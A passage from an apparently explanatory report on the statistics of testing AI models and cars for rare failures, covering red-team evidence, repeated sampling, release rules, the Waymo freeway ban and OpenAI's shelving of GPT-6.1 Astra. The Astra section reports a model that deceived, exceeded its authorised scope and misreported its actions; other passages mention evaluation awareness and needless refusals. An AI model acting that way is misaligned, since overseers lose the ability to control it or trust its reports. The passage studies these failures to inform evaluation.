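| Random tests, all passed | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.00010% | 1 |

So after 3,000 tests without a failure, the model could still fail about 1,000 times a day. This figure is an upper limit, and the model may never fail at all.

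Supporting a limit of one failure a day takes three million tests with no failures. Random coding tasks cost Asgari and colleagues 45 cents each. At that price, the tests would cost $1.35 million, assuming three million different tasks could be found.

A tester who sees one failure needs about 4,700 tests to claim a limit of 0.1%, instead of the 3,000 needed with no failures. Bertolino and Strigini (1996) explain in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* that if the developers repair the failure, the test count goes back to zero because the repair may not have worked.

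The limit also depends on the grader. If the grader detects only half of all failures, 3,000 tests with no detected failures are consistent with up to about 2,000 failures a day.

### Why testing alone cannot show ultra-high reliability

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini consider this reasonable in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

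In the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test such a system, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The system in their example has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, so it fails once in ten billion hours on average. A tester would wait more than a million years for the first failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. The 10,000 copies would have to run without a failure for about three times as long to show with 95% confidence that the system was this reliable.

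Butler and Finelli also considered whether testers could save time by extrapolating from earlier repairs. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell steeply as programmers removed its first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

They found an exception for systems that receive few inputs and that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time to the first failure in testing drops to 1.3 years. A popular chatbot handles too many inputs to benefit from this.

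Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. If the observer had no earlier opinion about the failure rate, and a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, then

chance of no failure for a further time t = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for some time without failing therefore has an even chance of running for that long again without failing. To have even odds of lasting another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion hours without a failure. Counting conversations instead of hours, an observer who has seen 3,000 clean conversations should give only a 0.3% chance that the next million will all be clean.

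An observer who already trusts the system can claim more, but most of that confidence comes from the earlier belief. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a tester who wants even odds of a million hours without failure but can test for only 1,000 hours. The tester would need to believe in the million hours almost completely before starting.

A developer's record is one source of such belief, but a limited one. If a development method has succeeded in all n attempts, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has about an 8% chance of falling short. This calculation also assumes that the next product is similar to the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure the similarity of software.

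According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical class of software, but also says that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) objected to readers who thought their earlier work had set a fixed numerical limit. What testers can show depends on the system and the budget, and cheaper computing had made much larger tests possible. But as testers run more tests, doubts about the test set-up and the grader start to matter more than the number of tests.

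### The chance that the model is free of the failure

A tester may not need to estimate a tiny failure rate if the model plausibly doesn't have the failure at all. Bertolino and Strigini study this approach for ordinary programs. Passing every test suggests a program is free of faults only if a faulty program would probably have failed at least one.

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is free of a certain failure, and runs 3,000 random tests without seeing it. If a model with the failure would show it once in 1,000 conversations, the chance that this model is free of it rises to 95%. If the failure would appear only once in a million conversations, the chance rises only to 50.07%.

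It may be reasonable to believe that a language model has no fault that would cause one kind of failure, such as revealing one customer's address to another, though hardly anyone would believe it has no faults at all. To support the narrower belief with tests, the tester has to know how often a model with such a fault would fail. Bertolino and Strigini point out that nobody can measure this until they have found the fault.

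### How much evidence a clean result provides

Kaur compares two possibilities, that a model produces harmful outputs at a rate p or at half that rate. If n independent prompts produce no harmful output, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

and the tester multiplies the odds of the higher rate by this number. With 520 prompts and a rate of 1%, the ratio is 0.07, so the odds fall by a factor of about 14. With a rate of 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, and the odds hardly change.

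The number of prompts a tester needs therefore depends on the harm rate and on how strong the evidence has to be:

| Standard for a clean result | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Less than a 5% chance of a clean result at this rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cuts the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
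| Cuts the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The 5% standard is the same as the rule of three. The hundredfold standard would suit a regulator who starts out thinking a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one.

Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest change in the odds that one result can produce. A clean result from 100,000 prompts can at least halve the odds only if the harm rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. This limit depends on the comparison, and would be about 0.7 in 100,000 if the alternative were a model that never produced harmful outputs.

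A clean result can be very informative about common failures. If a model's harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, the higher rate would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, and the lower rate between two and three. Seeing only one therefore favours the lower rate, reducing the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about seven. Seeing none is even stronger evidence for the lower rate.

Kaur examined eight public sets of test prompts, the largest of which had 2,100. Most are big enough to meet the 5% standard at a harm rate of 1%, but none is big enough at 0.1%. For one set of 313 prompts, a harm rate of 0.1% would leave a 73% chance of seeing no harmful responses.

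Prompts written from a few templates provide less evidence than their number suggests. If 520 prompts come in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family, they provide about as much evidence as 153 independent prompts. At a 1% harm rate, that is enough to halve the odds but not to meet the 5% standard.

### When an adversary finds nothing

The same reasoning applies to a red team whose search fails. Let q₁ be the chance that the search would succeed against an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it would succeed against a model whose risk is acceptable. A failed search multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

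(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

| Chance of success against an unsafe model | Chance of success against a safe model | Effect of a failed search on the odds that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | Divides them by 9 |
| 90% | 85% | Divides them by 1.5 |
| 90% | 90% | None |
| 1% | 0.01% | Divides them by 1.01 |

The rows with 90% use Kaur's illustrative figures. A failed search is strong evidence that a model is safe only if the search would usually succeed against an unsafe model and much less often against a safe one. A high ratio between those two success rates is not enough. The search in the last row is 100 times as likely to succeed against an unsafe model as against a safe one, but it nearly always fails against both, so its failure is weak evidence.

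A good search can provide as much evidence as many ordinary tests. A tester using a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to divide by nine the odds that the harm rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05%.

However, Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial. A red-teamer who makes 100 attempts, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared notes. Five failed campaigns of the kind in the second row would together divide the odds by 7.6, which is less than a single failed campaign of the kind in the first row would.

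Testers can estimate q₁ by running the search on a positive control, Kaur's term for a model that they know has the weakness. Developers often build such models but almost never report how often their searches succeed on them. Small control experiments leave q₁ very uncertain. If a search succeeds in nine of ten campaigns, the 95% interval for q₁ runs from about 56% to almost 100%. At the low end, with q₀ at 10%, a failed search would only halve the odds that the tested model has the weakness.

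The chance of success against a safe model, q₀, is harder to estimate because the tester first needs a model known to be safe. When q₀ is uncertain, Kaur suggests using a high estimate to avoid overstating the evidence.

The known weakness may also be easier to find than the unknown one. Bertolino and Strigini raise this problem with planting faults in a program to see whether tests catch them. In large, mature systems, many failures come from subtle interactions that are hard to imitate. They also expect any one testing method to become less effective over time, because programmers fix the faults it finds easily and leave those it tends to miss. A list of attacks that worked on 90% of older models might therefore work on far fewer unsafe models today. Evaluation awareness would weaken the evidence further if the model being tested recognises the search and the control model doesn't.

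### Asking the same question again

Testers can learn more from a prompt by running it many times and estimating its elicitation probability. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) ran each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times on five small open models trained to refuse such requests. They added no tricks to get past the models' safeguards. Another language model judged the answers.

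| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with one answer per request would have made four of these models look almost equally safe. Which model looks safer can also depend on the number of tries. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 tries.

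The right-hand column counts a request that nearly always gets a harmful answer the same as one that gets a single harmful answer in 10,000 tries. It measures how many requests can get a harmful answer, not how often the model gives one. Besides the number of tries, the two columns differ in how the model chose tokens. It took the most probable token at each step for the single answers and sampled randomly for the repeated ones.

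Even a very accurate judge could distort such a test. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to have at least one harmful answer even if the model never gave one. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false alarms were rarer than this, at least for that model's answers. If false alarms were equally likely on every request, a rate of two in 100,000 could explain all of its 17.9%.

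Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, ran a set of safety prompts 100 times each at several temperatures. About 5.5% of answers were failures at temperature 0 and 7.6% at temperature 1. Broadwater argues that running each prompt only one to three times can miss such failures. The average alone doesn't show this, since a 5.5% failure rate could come from one prompt in 18 that always fails, which a single run would reveal.

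New prompts are still better than repeated ones for estimating an average failure rate. Repeating each prompt helps testers find the ones that fail only rarely and judge what a persistent attacker could achieve.

Reports of repeated tests should make clear whether they count prompts or answers. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on an early model, Claude 2, which answered each of 328 prompts five times. For four prompts, the model gave at least one answer that the grader judged more harmful than a standard refusal. So 1.2% of the prompts got a bad answer, but the report doesn't give the share of answers that were bad. That share could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%, depending on whether each of the four prompts got one bad answer or as many as five.

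### Measuring small probabilities with fewer samples

Running every prompt 10,000 times is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduced the cost by sampling from an altered version of each model that gave harmful answers more often. They then corrected for the alteration:

estimated elicitation probability = (1/k) · Σᵢ [P(answerᵢ) / A(answerᵢ)] · harmfulᵢ

Here k is the number of answers sampled, P and A are the probabilities that the original and altered models give an answer, and harmfulᵢ is 1 if answer i is harmful and 0 otherwise. This is the reweighting formula from earlier, applied to a model's answers instead of users' inputs.

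The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples could be enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 that an answer is harmful. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer.

Angell and colleagues also applied the method to harmless questions, estimating how often two of the models flattered the user or made up facts. The method was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling with the same number of answers, and its advantage grew as the behaviour became rarer.

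As with any reweighting, the altered model must be able to give every harmful answer that the original can, and answers with very large weights can make the estimate unstable. The tester also needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot use the method if the developer keeps these private.

The smallest estimates are hard to check. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was five in a trillion, far too low for 10,000 ordinary samples to confirm or refute. Even if the probability were one in 1,000, a test of 10,000 samples would produce only about ten harmful answers, and the 95% interval would run from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000.

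### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A tester who knows the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 prompts may want to forecast the highest one among 100,000. Jones and colleagues do this by extending the pattern among the riskiest prompts in the test. They turn each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

The score rises as p rises. They then plot the scores of the riskiest prompts against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, predicts that for many distributions these points lie close to a straight line:

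log(share of prompts with at least this score) = a · score + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores and follow the line to rarer prompts. In an invented example, a tester measures the first two rows of this table and extrapolates the rest:

| Share of prompts at least this risky | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% (measured) |
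| 1 in 10,000 | 0.56% (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1% (forecast) |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.4% (forecast) |

On a straight line, each tenfold increase in rarity multiplies the logarithm of the probability by the same number, here 0.75. The tester would forecast that the riskiest of 100,000 prompts gets a harmful answer about 2% of the time, although no tested prompt got one more than about 0.1% of the time.

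Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on their large collections of machine-written queries about dangerous substances. They made forecasts from a small part of each collection and compared them with results from the rest. In most of these tests, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer directly from the model, which takes much less computation than sampling but leaves out other harmful answers.

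In tests that used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. In a wider set of tests, with as few as 100 queries, 72% were that close and the typical error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the worst 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the top ten, was typically off by a factor of about 250.

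A forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it makes a model look safer than it is. The straight-line method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

Jones and colleagues also tried a more realistic measure on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling its answers and counting those that contained a key piece of harmful information. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

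In another experiment, the researchers varied the instructions that a developer might give a model. They forecast the highest probability that the model would answer a multiple-choice question with a misaligned option, such as one that increased its own power. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 points when no tested instruction had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

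Red teams can use these forecasts to plan a search. Jones and colleagues tried to predict whether a cheap model writing many attacks or an expensive one writing fewer would find the riskiest prompt. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. Their accuracy rose to 79% when the two results differed by a factor of more than 100.

The straight line is an assumption about untested prompts, and it can fail if the riskiest prompts are of a different kind from the rest. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 causes a failure for reasons unrelated to what makes the other prompts risky. A test of 900 prompts has a 98% chance of including none of these, in which case the ten highest scores would not reveal the problem. A set of 90,000 prompts has an 83% chance of including at least one. The rule of three still applies here because it assumes nothing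 about how failures are distributed, but after 900 tests without a failure, the upper limit it gives for the failure rate is about one in 300.

### When future inputs differ from those tested

All these methods assume that future inputs will resemble the tested ones. Kaur points out that, without this assumption, passing a test without failures puts no limit on how often the system could fail in use, because inputs that were very rare in the test could make up nearly all of the traffic.

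Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The test prompts may still resemble real attackers' requests, which are rare in ordinary traffic.

Angell and colleagues also had a language model rewrite 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. These small changes in wording often changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For the Phi-4 request with an estimated probability of five in a trillion, one rewrite had an estimated probability of 1.5 in 1,000. Picking the highest of 25 estimates favours ones that are too high by chance, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewrites with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner.

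They then used 30% of the 7,725 rewrites to forecast how risky the worst of the others would be, with good results. But they split the rewrites at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups. The forecasts were therefore tested mostly on new wordings of familiar requests, which are easier to forecast than new requests.

Jones and colleagues likewise drew their test queries and their "future" queries from the same collection. They suggest that developers get realistic inputs from past traffic or a small trial release, and keep updating the forecast as new queries arrive after release. They acknowledge that attackers may change their queries in response to the model, but they did not test how accurate the forecasts are when that happens. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks that testers could use to measure this, and thinks building one matters more than enlarging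 existing test sets.

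## How a release decision should weigh average pass rates against failure pockets

After testing, a company deciding whether to release a model may know roughly how often the model fails overall, how often it fails in a few groups of inputs, and how common undetected failures could be. The pass rate is a poor guide when some failures do far more damage than others, because it counts them all equally.

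### Expected harm

A company can instead give the failures in each group a cost. If group h makes up a share wₕ of use and has a failure rate of pₕ, and a failure there costs cₕ on average, then

expected harm per conversation = Σₕ wₕ · pₕ · cₕ

Zhao lists expected severity per task as one possible measure for language model services and notes that frequent harmless errors can make a system unreliable without making it unsafe.

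The invented assistant from earlier sections handles a million conversations a day. With the same costs as before, 1 for an ordinary failure and 100 for a pocket failure, the daily harm is:

| | Failures a day | Cost of each | Harm a day | Share of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 999 | 1 | 999 | 2% |
| Failure pocket | 400 | 100 | 40,000 | 98% |

The pass rate is 99.86%, but 98% of the harm comes from a pocket containing a thousandth of the conversations. Removing every failure outside that pocket would raise the pass rate to 99.96% but reduce the harm by only 2%. The developers would reduce the harm by 10% if they removed a tenth of the failures inside it, though the pass rate would barely change.

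The figure of 100 is a judgement that people will disagree about, but the disagreement may not matter much. If a failure in the pocket is 10 times as bad as an ordinary one, the pocket still causes 80% of the harm, and it causes more than half if a failure there is over 2.5 times as bad.

### When the same people meet most of the failures

Expected harm adds up failures regardless of who suffers them. Someone who has ten conversations in a day has a 99.4% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.6¹⁰) if all ten fall in the pocket, compared with about 1% if all ten are ordinary.

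Suppose the assistant has 100,000 users who each have ten conversations a day, and all the pocket conversations belong to 100 of them. On a typical day, 99 of those 100 people encounter a failure, with an average of four failures each. About 995 of the other 99,900 users also encounter one. If the pocket conversations came from 1,000 different people instead, 400 of them would encounter one failure each. The pass rate and the expected harm would be the same in both cases.

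These figures assume that every pocket conversation has the same 40% chance of failing. If 40 of the 100 people had a kind of request that always failed and the other 60 never had a problem, there would still be 400 failures a day, but those 40 would get a bad answer every time.

Failures can do more harm when they fall repeatedly on the same people. Someone who gets the same wrong medical advice ten times may be more likely to act on it than someone who gets it once and a correct answer the other nine times. A company that believes this can give repeated failures more weight. Weighting failures by harm doesn't capture the further objection that the company is selling 100 people a product that hardly works for them. Reporting the share of users who encounter frequent failures, alongside the average pass rate, would at least make this visible.

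### Three rules for release

Suppose the company already has an assistant in use and is considering three replacements. The "new" version is the one from the running example. The "retrained" version went through further training that repaired most of the pocket but caused more ordinary failures. The "cautious" version refuses so many harmless requests that it fails in 3% of ordinary conversations.

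| Version | Ordinary failure rate | Pocket failure rate | Overall failure rate | Pocket failures a day | Harm a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 0.3% | 60% | 0.36% | 600 | 62,997 |
| New | 0.1% | 40% | 0.14% | 400 | 40,999 |
| Retrained | 0.2% | 4% | 0.20% | 40 | 5,998 |
| Cautious | 3% | 1% | 3.0% | 10 | 30,970 |

**A limit on the average.** The company could release any version with an overall failure rate below 0.15%. It can check this with a random sample, without defining groups or agreeing on how harmful each failure is. Undiscovered pockets still count towards the average in proportion to their use. If all failures were about equally bad, the version with the lowest average failure rate would also do the least harm. Here, only the new version meets the limit, but it does almost seven times as much harm as the retrained version.

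The company could instead require a failure rate below 5% in every group. The best argument for this rule is that the overall failure rate would then also be below 5%, whatever mix of groups the requests come from, because an average can't be higher than its highest component. The same is true for a single user, provided that the user's requests in each group fail no more often than that group's average. The limit also holds if use shifts from one group to another, as long as behaviour within each group stays the same. And the company can't make up for a very high failure rate in one group by doing slightly better in the others.

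The rule increases failures when the new version is the only one ready for release. It blocks that version and leaves the existing one in use, which causes 200 more pocket failures and about 2,000 more ordinary failures every day than the new version would. The existing version also breaks the limit, but the rule doesn't affect it because the rule applies only to releases.

The result also depends on how the company groups the inputs. If it merged the pocket into a group that made up 10% of traffic, the new version would fail in only 0.5% of that group's conversations and easily meet the limit. If it split the inputs finely enough, nearly any model would always fail on some group.

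**The lowest harm under a cap.** The company could set a maximum number of severe failures, such as 50 a day, and choose the version with the lowest expected harm among those that meet it. If all the severe failures are in the pocket, the retrained and cautious versions qualify, and the company would choose the retrained one because its expected harm is lower. Expected harm counts every kind of failure, including needless refusals. The cap limits the damage if the company has underestimated how bad a severe failure is.

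A cap that is too tight can do more harm than good. With a limit of 30 severe failures a day, the rule would select the cautious version, which would prevent 30 severe failures but add about 28,000 ordinary ones. That makes sense only if a severe failure is more than 930 times as bad as an ordinary one. If no version meets the cap, the rule doesn't select one, and the company may keep an existing product that exceeds the cap by even more.

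The cap is also harder to check than the average. A random sample would need about 60,000 tests without a severe failure to support a cap of 50 in a million. Testing inside the pocket requires far fewer tests, because the cap corresponds to a pocket failure rate of 5%. If 4% of pocket tests failed, about 1,400 of them would support the cap at 95% confidence. But those tests provide no evidence about severe failures elsewhere, so the company also needs a random sample and a search for other pockets.

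The harm rule with a cap fits this example best of the three, provided the company also compares each candidate with the product it would replace. A version that exceeds the cap is still an improvement if it has fewer severe failures than the existing product and no more failures of any other kind.

### How precise the figures need to be

The company may be able to choose a version without agreeing on exactly how much worse a pocket failure is than an ordinary one. The retrained version does less harm than the new one if a pocket failure is more than about 2.8 times as bad as an ordinary failure, and less harm than the cautious one if a pocket failure is less than 930 times as bad. People who put the figure at 10 and people who put it at 100 should therefore both choose the retrained version.

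If 20 of 50 random pocket tests fail, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 26% to 55%, which puts the new version's daily harm between about 27,000 and 56,000. Even the low end is more than four times the retrained version's harm, so running thousands more tests on the new version's pocket would not change the choice between them. More tests would be worth running if the two versions were close, or if the company doubted that the retraining had worked.

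### Hostile users, irreversible harm and very small groups

If someone could profit from a failure, the company should estimate expected harm using the share of traffic that attackers could bring to the pocket, rather than its current share. If the pocket grew from 0.1% to 5% of traffic, the new version's expected harm would be about 49 times as high, even if the failure rate inside it did not rise.

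The risk of irreversible harm is a reason to wait for more evidence before releasing a model, since a company that waits can still release it later. It can refund a customer who got wrong advice about a bill, but it can't reverse a death or take back model weights that strangers have downloaded.

However, waiting can be the riskier choice, because the product already in use may also cause irreversible harm. If retraining will take 30 days, releasing the new version in the meantime prevents about 660,000 units of harm compared with keeping the existing one. This assumes that the release does not delay the retraining or attract attackers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, makes the same argument about cars. It cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which found that deploying automated cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers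 could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

Very small groups are difficult for a different reason. Suppose ten conversations a day belong to another pocket with a 40% failure rate. If each failure does 100 units of harm, they add only 400 units a day, or about 1% of the new version's total, but a worst-group limit would still block the release. If each failure did 10,000 units of harm, those ten conversations would do as much harm as the main pocket, so a group's small size alone is not a good reason to ignore it.

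Small samples can also make a harmless group look dangerous. If a company tests 100 groups that all truly fail 2% of the time, with 50 tests in each, there is an 83% chance that at least one group will appear to fail 8% of the time or more. The company should therefore run 50 new tests in any group that looks bad and judge it only on those results. A group with a true failure rate of 2% would have less than a 2% chance of looking that bad again.

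### Options between release and refusal

A company that knows where a failure pocket lies can close it off, for example by adding a filter that detects conversations in the pocket and either sends a fixed reply or passes the user to a person.

Suppose a filter catches 90% of the new version's pocket conversations and wrongly flags one in a thousand ordinary ones. If each blocked conversation costs 1, because the user did not get an answer from the assistant, the daily harm is:

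| | Harm a day |
|---|---|
| Ordinary failures | 998 |
| Ordinary conversations blocked by mistake | 999 |
| Pocket conversations blocked | 900 |
| Failures in pocket conversations that the filter missed | 4,000 |
| Total | 6,897 |

The filter reduces the harm by 83%, but it also lowers the pass rate from 99.86% to about 99.71% because each blocked conversation counts as a failure. It would be worth having even if it wrongly flagged up to 3.5% of ordinary conversations. The weak assumption is that the missed conversations fail 40% of the time. If the filter missed the hardest ones and they all failed, the total would be about 12,900.

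Zhao argues that when a model is one part of a larger service, its reliability requirement should account for safeguards and recovery elsewhere in the service. A model that is unacceptable alone may be acceptable behind a filter, but the company then has to test the two together, including against people who try to get past the filter.

A staged release limits how many people a hidden pocket can harm. If the company gave the new version a random 1% of conversations, about ten a day would fall in the pocket and about four would fail. The chance of at least one pocket failure on the first day would be 98%, and the expected harm would be 1% of that from a full release. But the company would also have to notice the failure, and if monitoring caught one pocket failure in ten, the chance of a warning on the first day would be only 33%. A staged release also works badly if the first users are employees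 or volunteers, who may never have conversations that fall in the pocket.

Monitoring after a full release produces warnings sooner because there are more failures to detect. With 400 pocket failures a day, a monitor that caught one in a hundred would have a 98% chance of finding one on the first day. Every week the company then took to respond would add about 280,000 units of harm. Monitoring is therefore most useful when the company can respond quickly, for example by switching off one feature, and when the first few failures are not disasters.

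### Why California barred Waymo from its freeways

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. They had 82% fewer injury crashes (841 fewer) than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo adjusts the human figure to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which is a form of reweighting. Its cars had about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 95% fewer than the 58 that human drivers would have had. Because three is so few, the 95% interval for that reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. Waymo does not yet have enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

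The average combines types of crash with very different results. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 169. Rear-end crashes made up about half of the injury crashes Waymo's cars had. The figures include crashes that other drivers caused.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101, a freeway near San Francisco. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the next day another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety".

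Waymo replied that the construction incident caused no injuries or collisions. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that the company then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

The ban is consistent with the 82% figure, which covers only surface streets. Waymo left freeways out because it had driven too few miles on them for a useful comparison. Even with more freeway miles, the crash rate would not include cars that drive into a construction zone without hitting anyone. The DMV was counting failures like these, which could lead to a severe crash.

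The case for a ban was probably much stronger because the failures continued after a repair. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May over similar incidents. Potter writes that the company filed a recall report in June, which described more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones, and later resumed service. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, quotes the DMV's finding of "recurring incursions" despite corrective actions, which means the repair had not removed the whole failure region.

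The DMV cannot calculate a failure rate from these incidents without knowing how many closures Waymo's cars handled correctly. Three cars that enter the same closure on the same day have probably made the same mistake, so they are closer to one failure than three. The absence of injuries is weak evidence that entering a closure is safe. Even if each entry independently had a 63% chance of injuring someone, there would be a 5% chance of no injuries across all three.

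California's decision resembles a limit on the worst group, but it avoids many of that rule's usual drawbacks because it stopped only freeway rides instead of the whole service. Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week on surface streets, where it has measured the 82% reduction. The ban could still do harm if people who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway travel with human drivers who crash more often there. No published comparison covers freeways, so the size of that effect is unknown.

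To return to freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. Driving more ordinary miles would be an inefficient way to show this, because most include no closures. Tests focused on many different closures would provide more evidence per mile, especially if they included layouts the engineers had not used when repairing the software.

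Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised another doubt about the average when he told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so older miles may come from a system that no longer exists. Waymo groups its releases together because separate figures would be much less precise. Before releasing a new version, it decides whether the version is safe enough using a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. It uses crash statistics only afterwards, to check that this process works.

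Waymo's results in Austin show how a worst-group rule can go wrong. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers overall but 4% higher in Austin, partly because the sample there was small. Waymo's own figures to June 2026, which cover 21 million miles in Austin, show 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had. The two studies count different kinds of crash, so the second doesn't prove that the first result was a fluke. But a regulator who had acted on the 4% figure would have removed the cars from Austin on very little evidence.

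### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and the other on reporting the actions it had taken.

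Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly at tasks done without human help. Its average pass rate over all tasks might well have supported releasing it.

That improvement would also have made the two weaknesses more dangerous. Suppose an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of exceeding its authority at each step. It will do so in about 0.2% of 20-step tasks and 9.5% of 1,000-step tasks. A model that people trust with longer tasks can therefore do more harm even if its failure rate per step stays the same.

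Each weakness also makes the other more harmful. Suppose an unauthorised action does 1 unit of harm if the agent reports it, because someone can reverse it, and 100 units if the agent hides it. If the agent hides 5% of such actions, the average harm per action is about 6 units. If it hides 20%, the average is about 21. If unauthorised actions also become 50% more common, the total harm is about five times as high. A company that evaluated the two weaknesses separately would see two moderate declines and could underestimate the risk. Requiring human approval for important steps would help only to the extent that the agent reported its actions honestly.

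Comparing a model with its predecessor avoids some of the problems with adversarial tests. If the new model fails more often on the same scenarios, that is evidence that something has got worse, even if neither model's failure rate applies to ordinary use. The comparison doesn't show whether the previous model was good enough.

A strict worst-case rule was also easier for OpenAI to justify than it is for a regulator of driverless cars. OpenAI's customers lost an improvement but not a safer product, because they still had GPT-6 Astra, which had done better on both evaluations. When a regulator takes a driverless car off the road, the replacement may be a human driver who crashes more often, so the same rule can do harm.

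In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be responsible for making it. The expected-harm formula gives one reason to agree, since whoever sets the harm values can determine the outcome. In the invented example, the cautious version does less harm than the new one if a pocket failure counts as 100. A company that bore only a tenth of that harm might count it as 10, and the new version would then appear to do about a sixth as much harm as the cautious one.

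### What laws and company policies tie to test results

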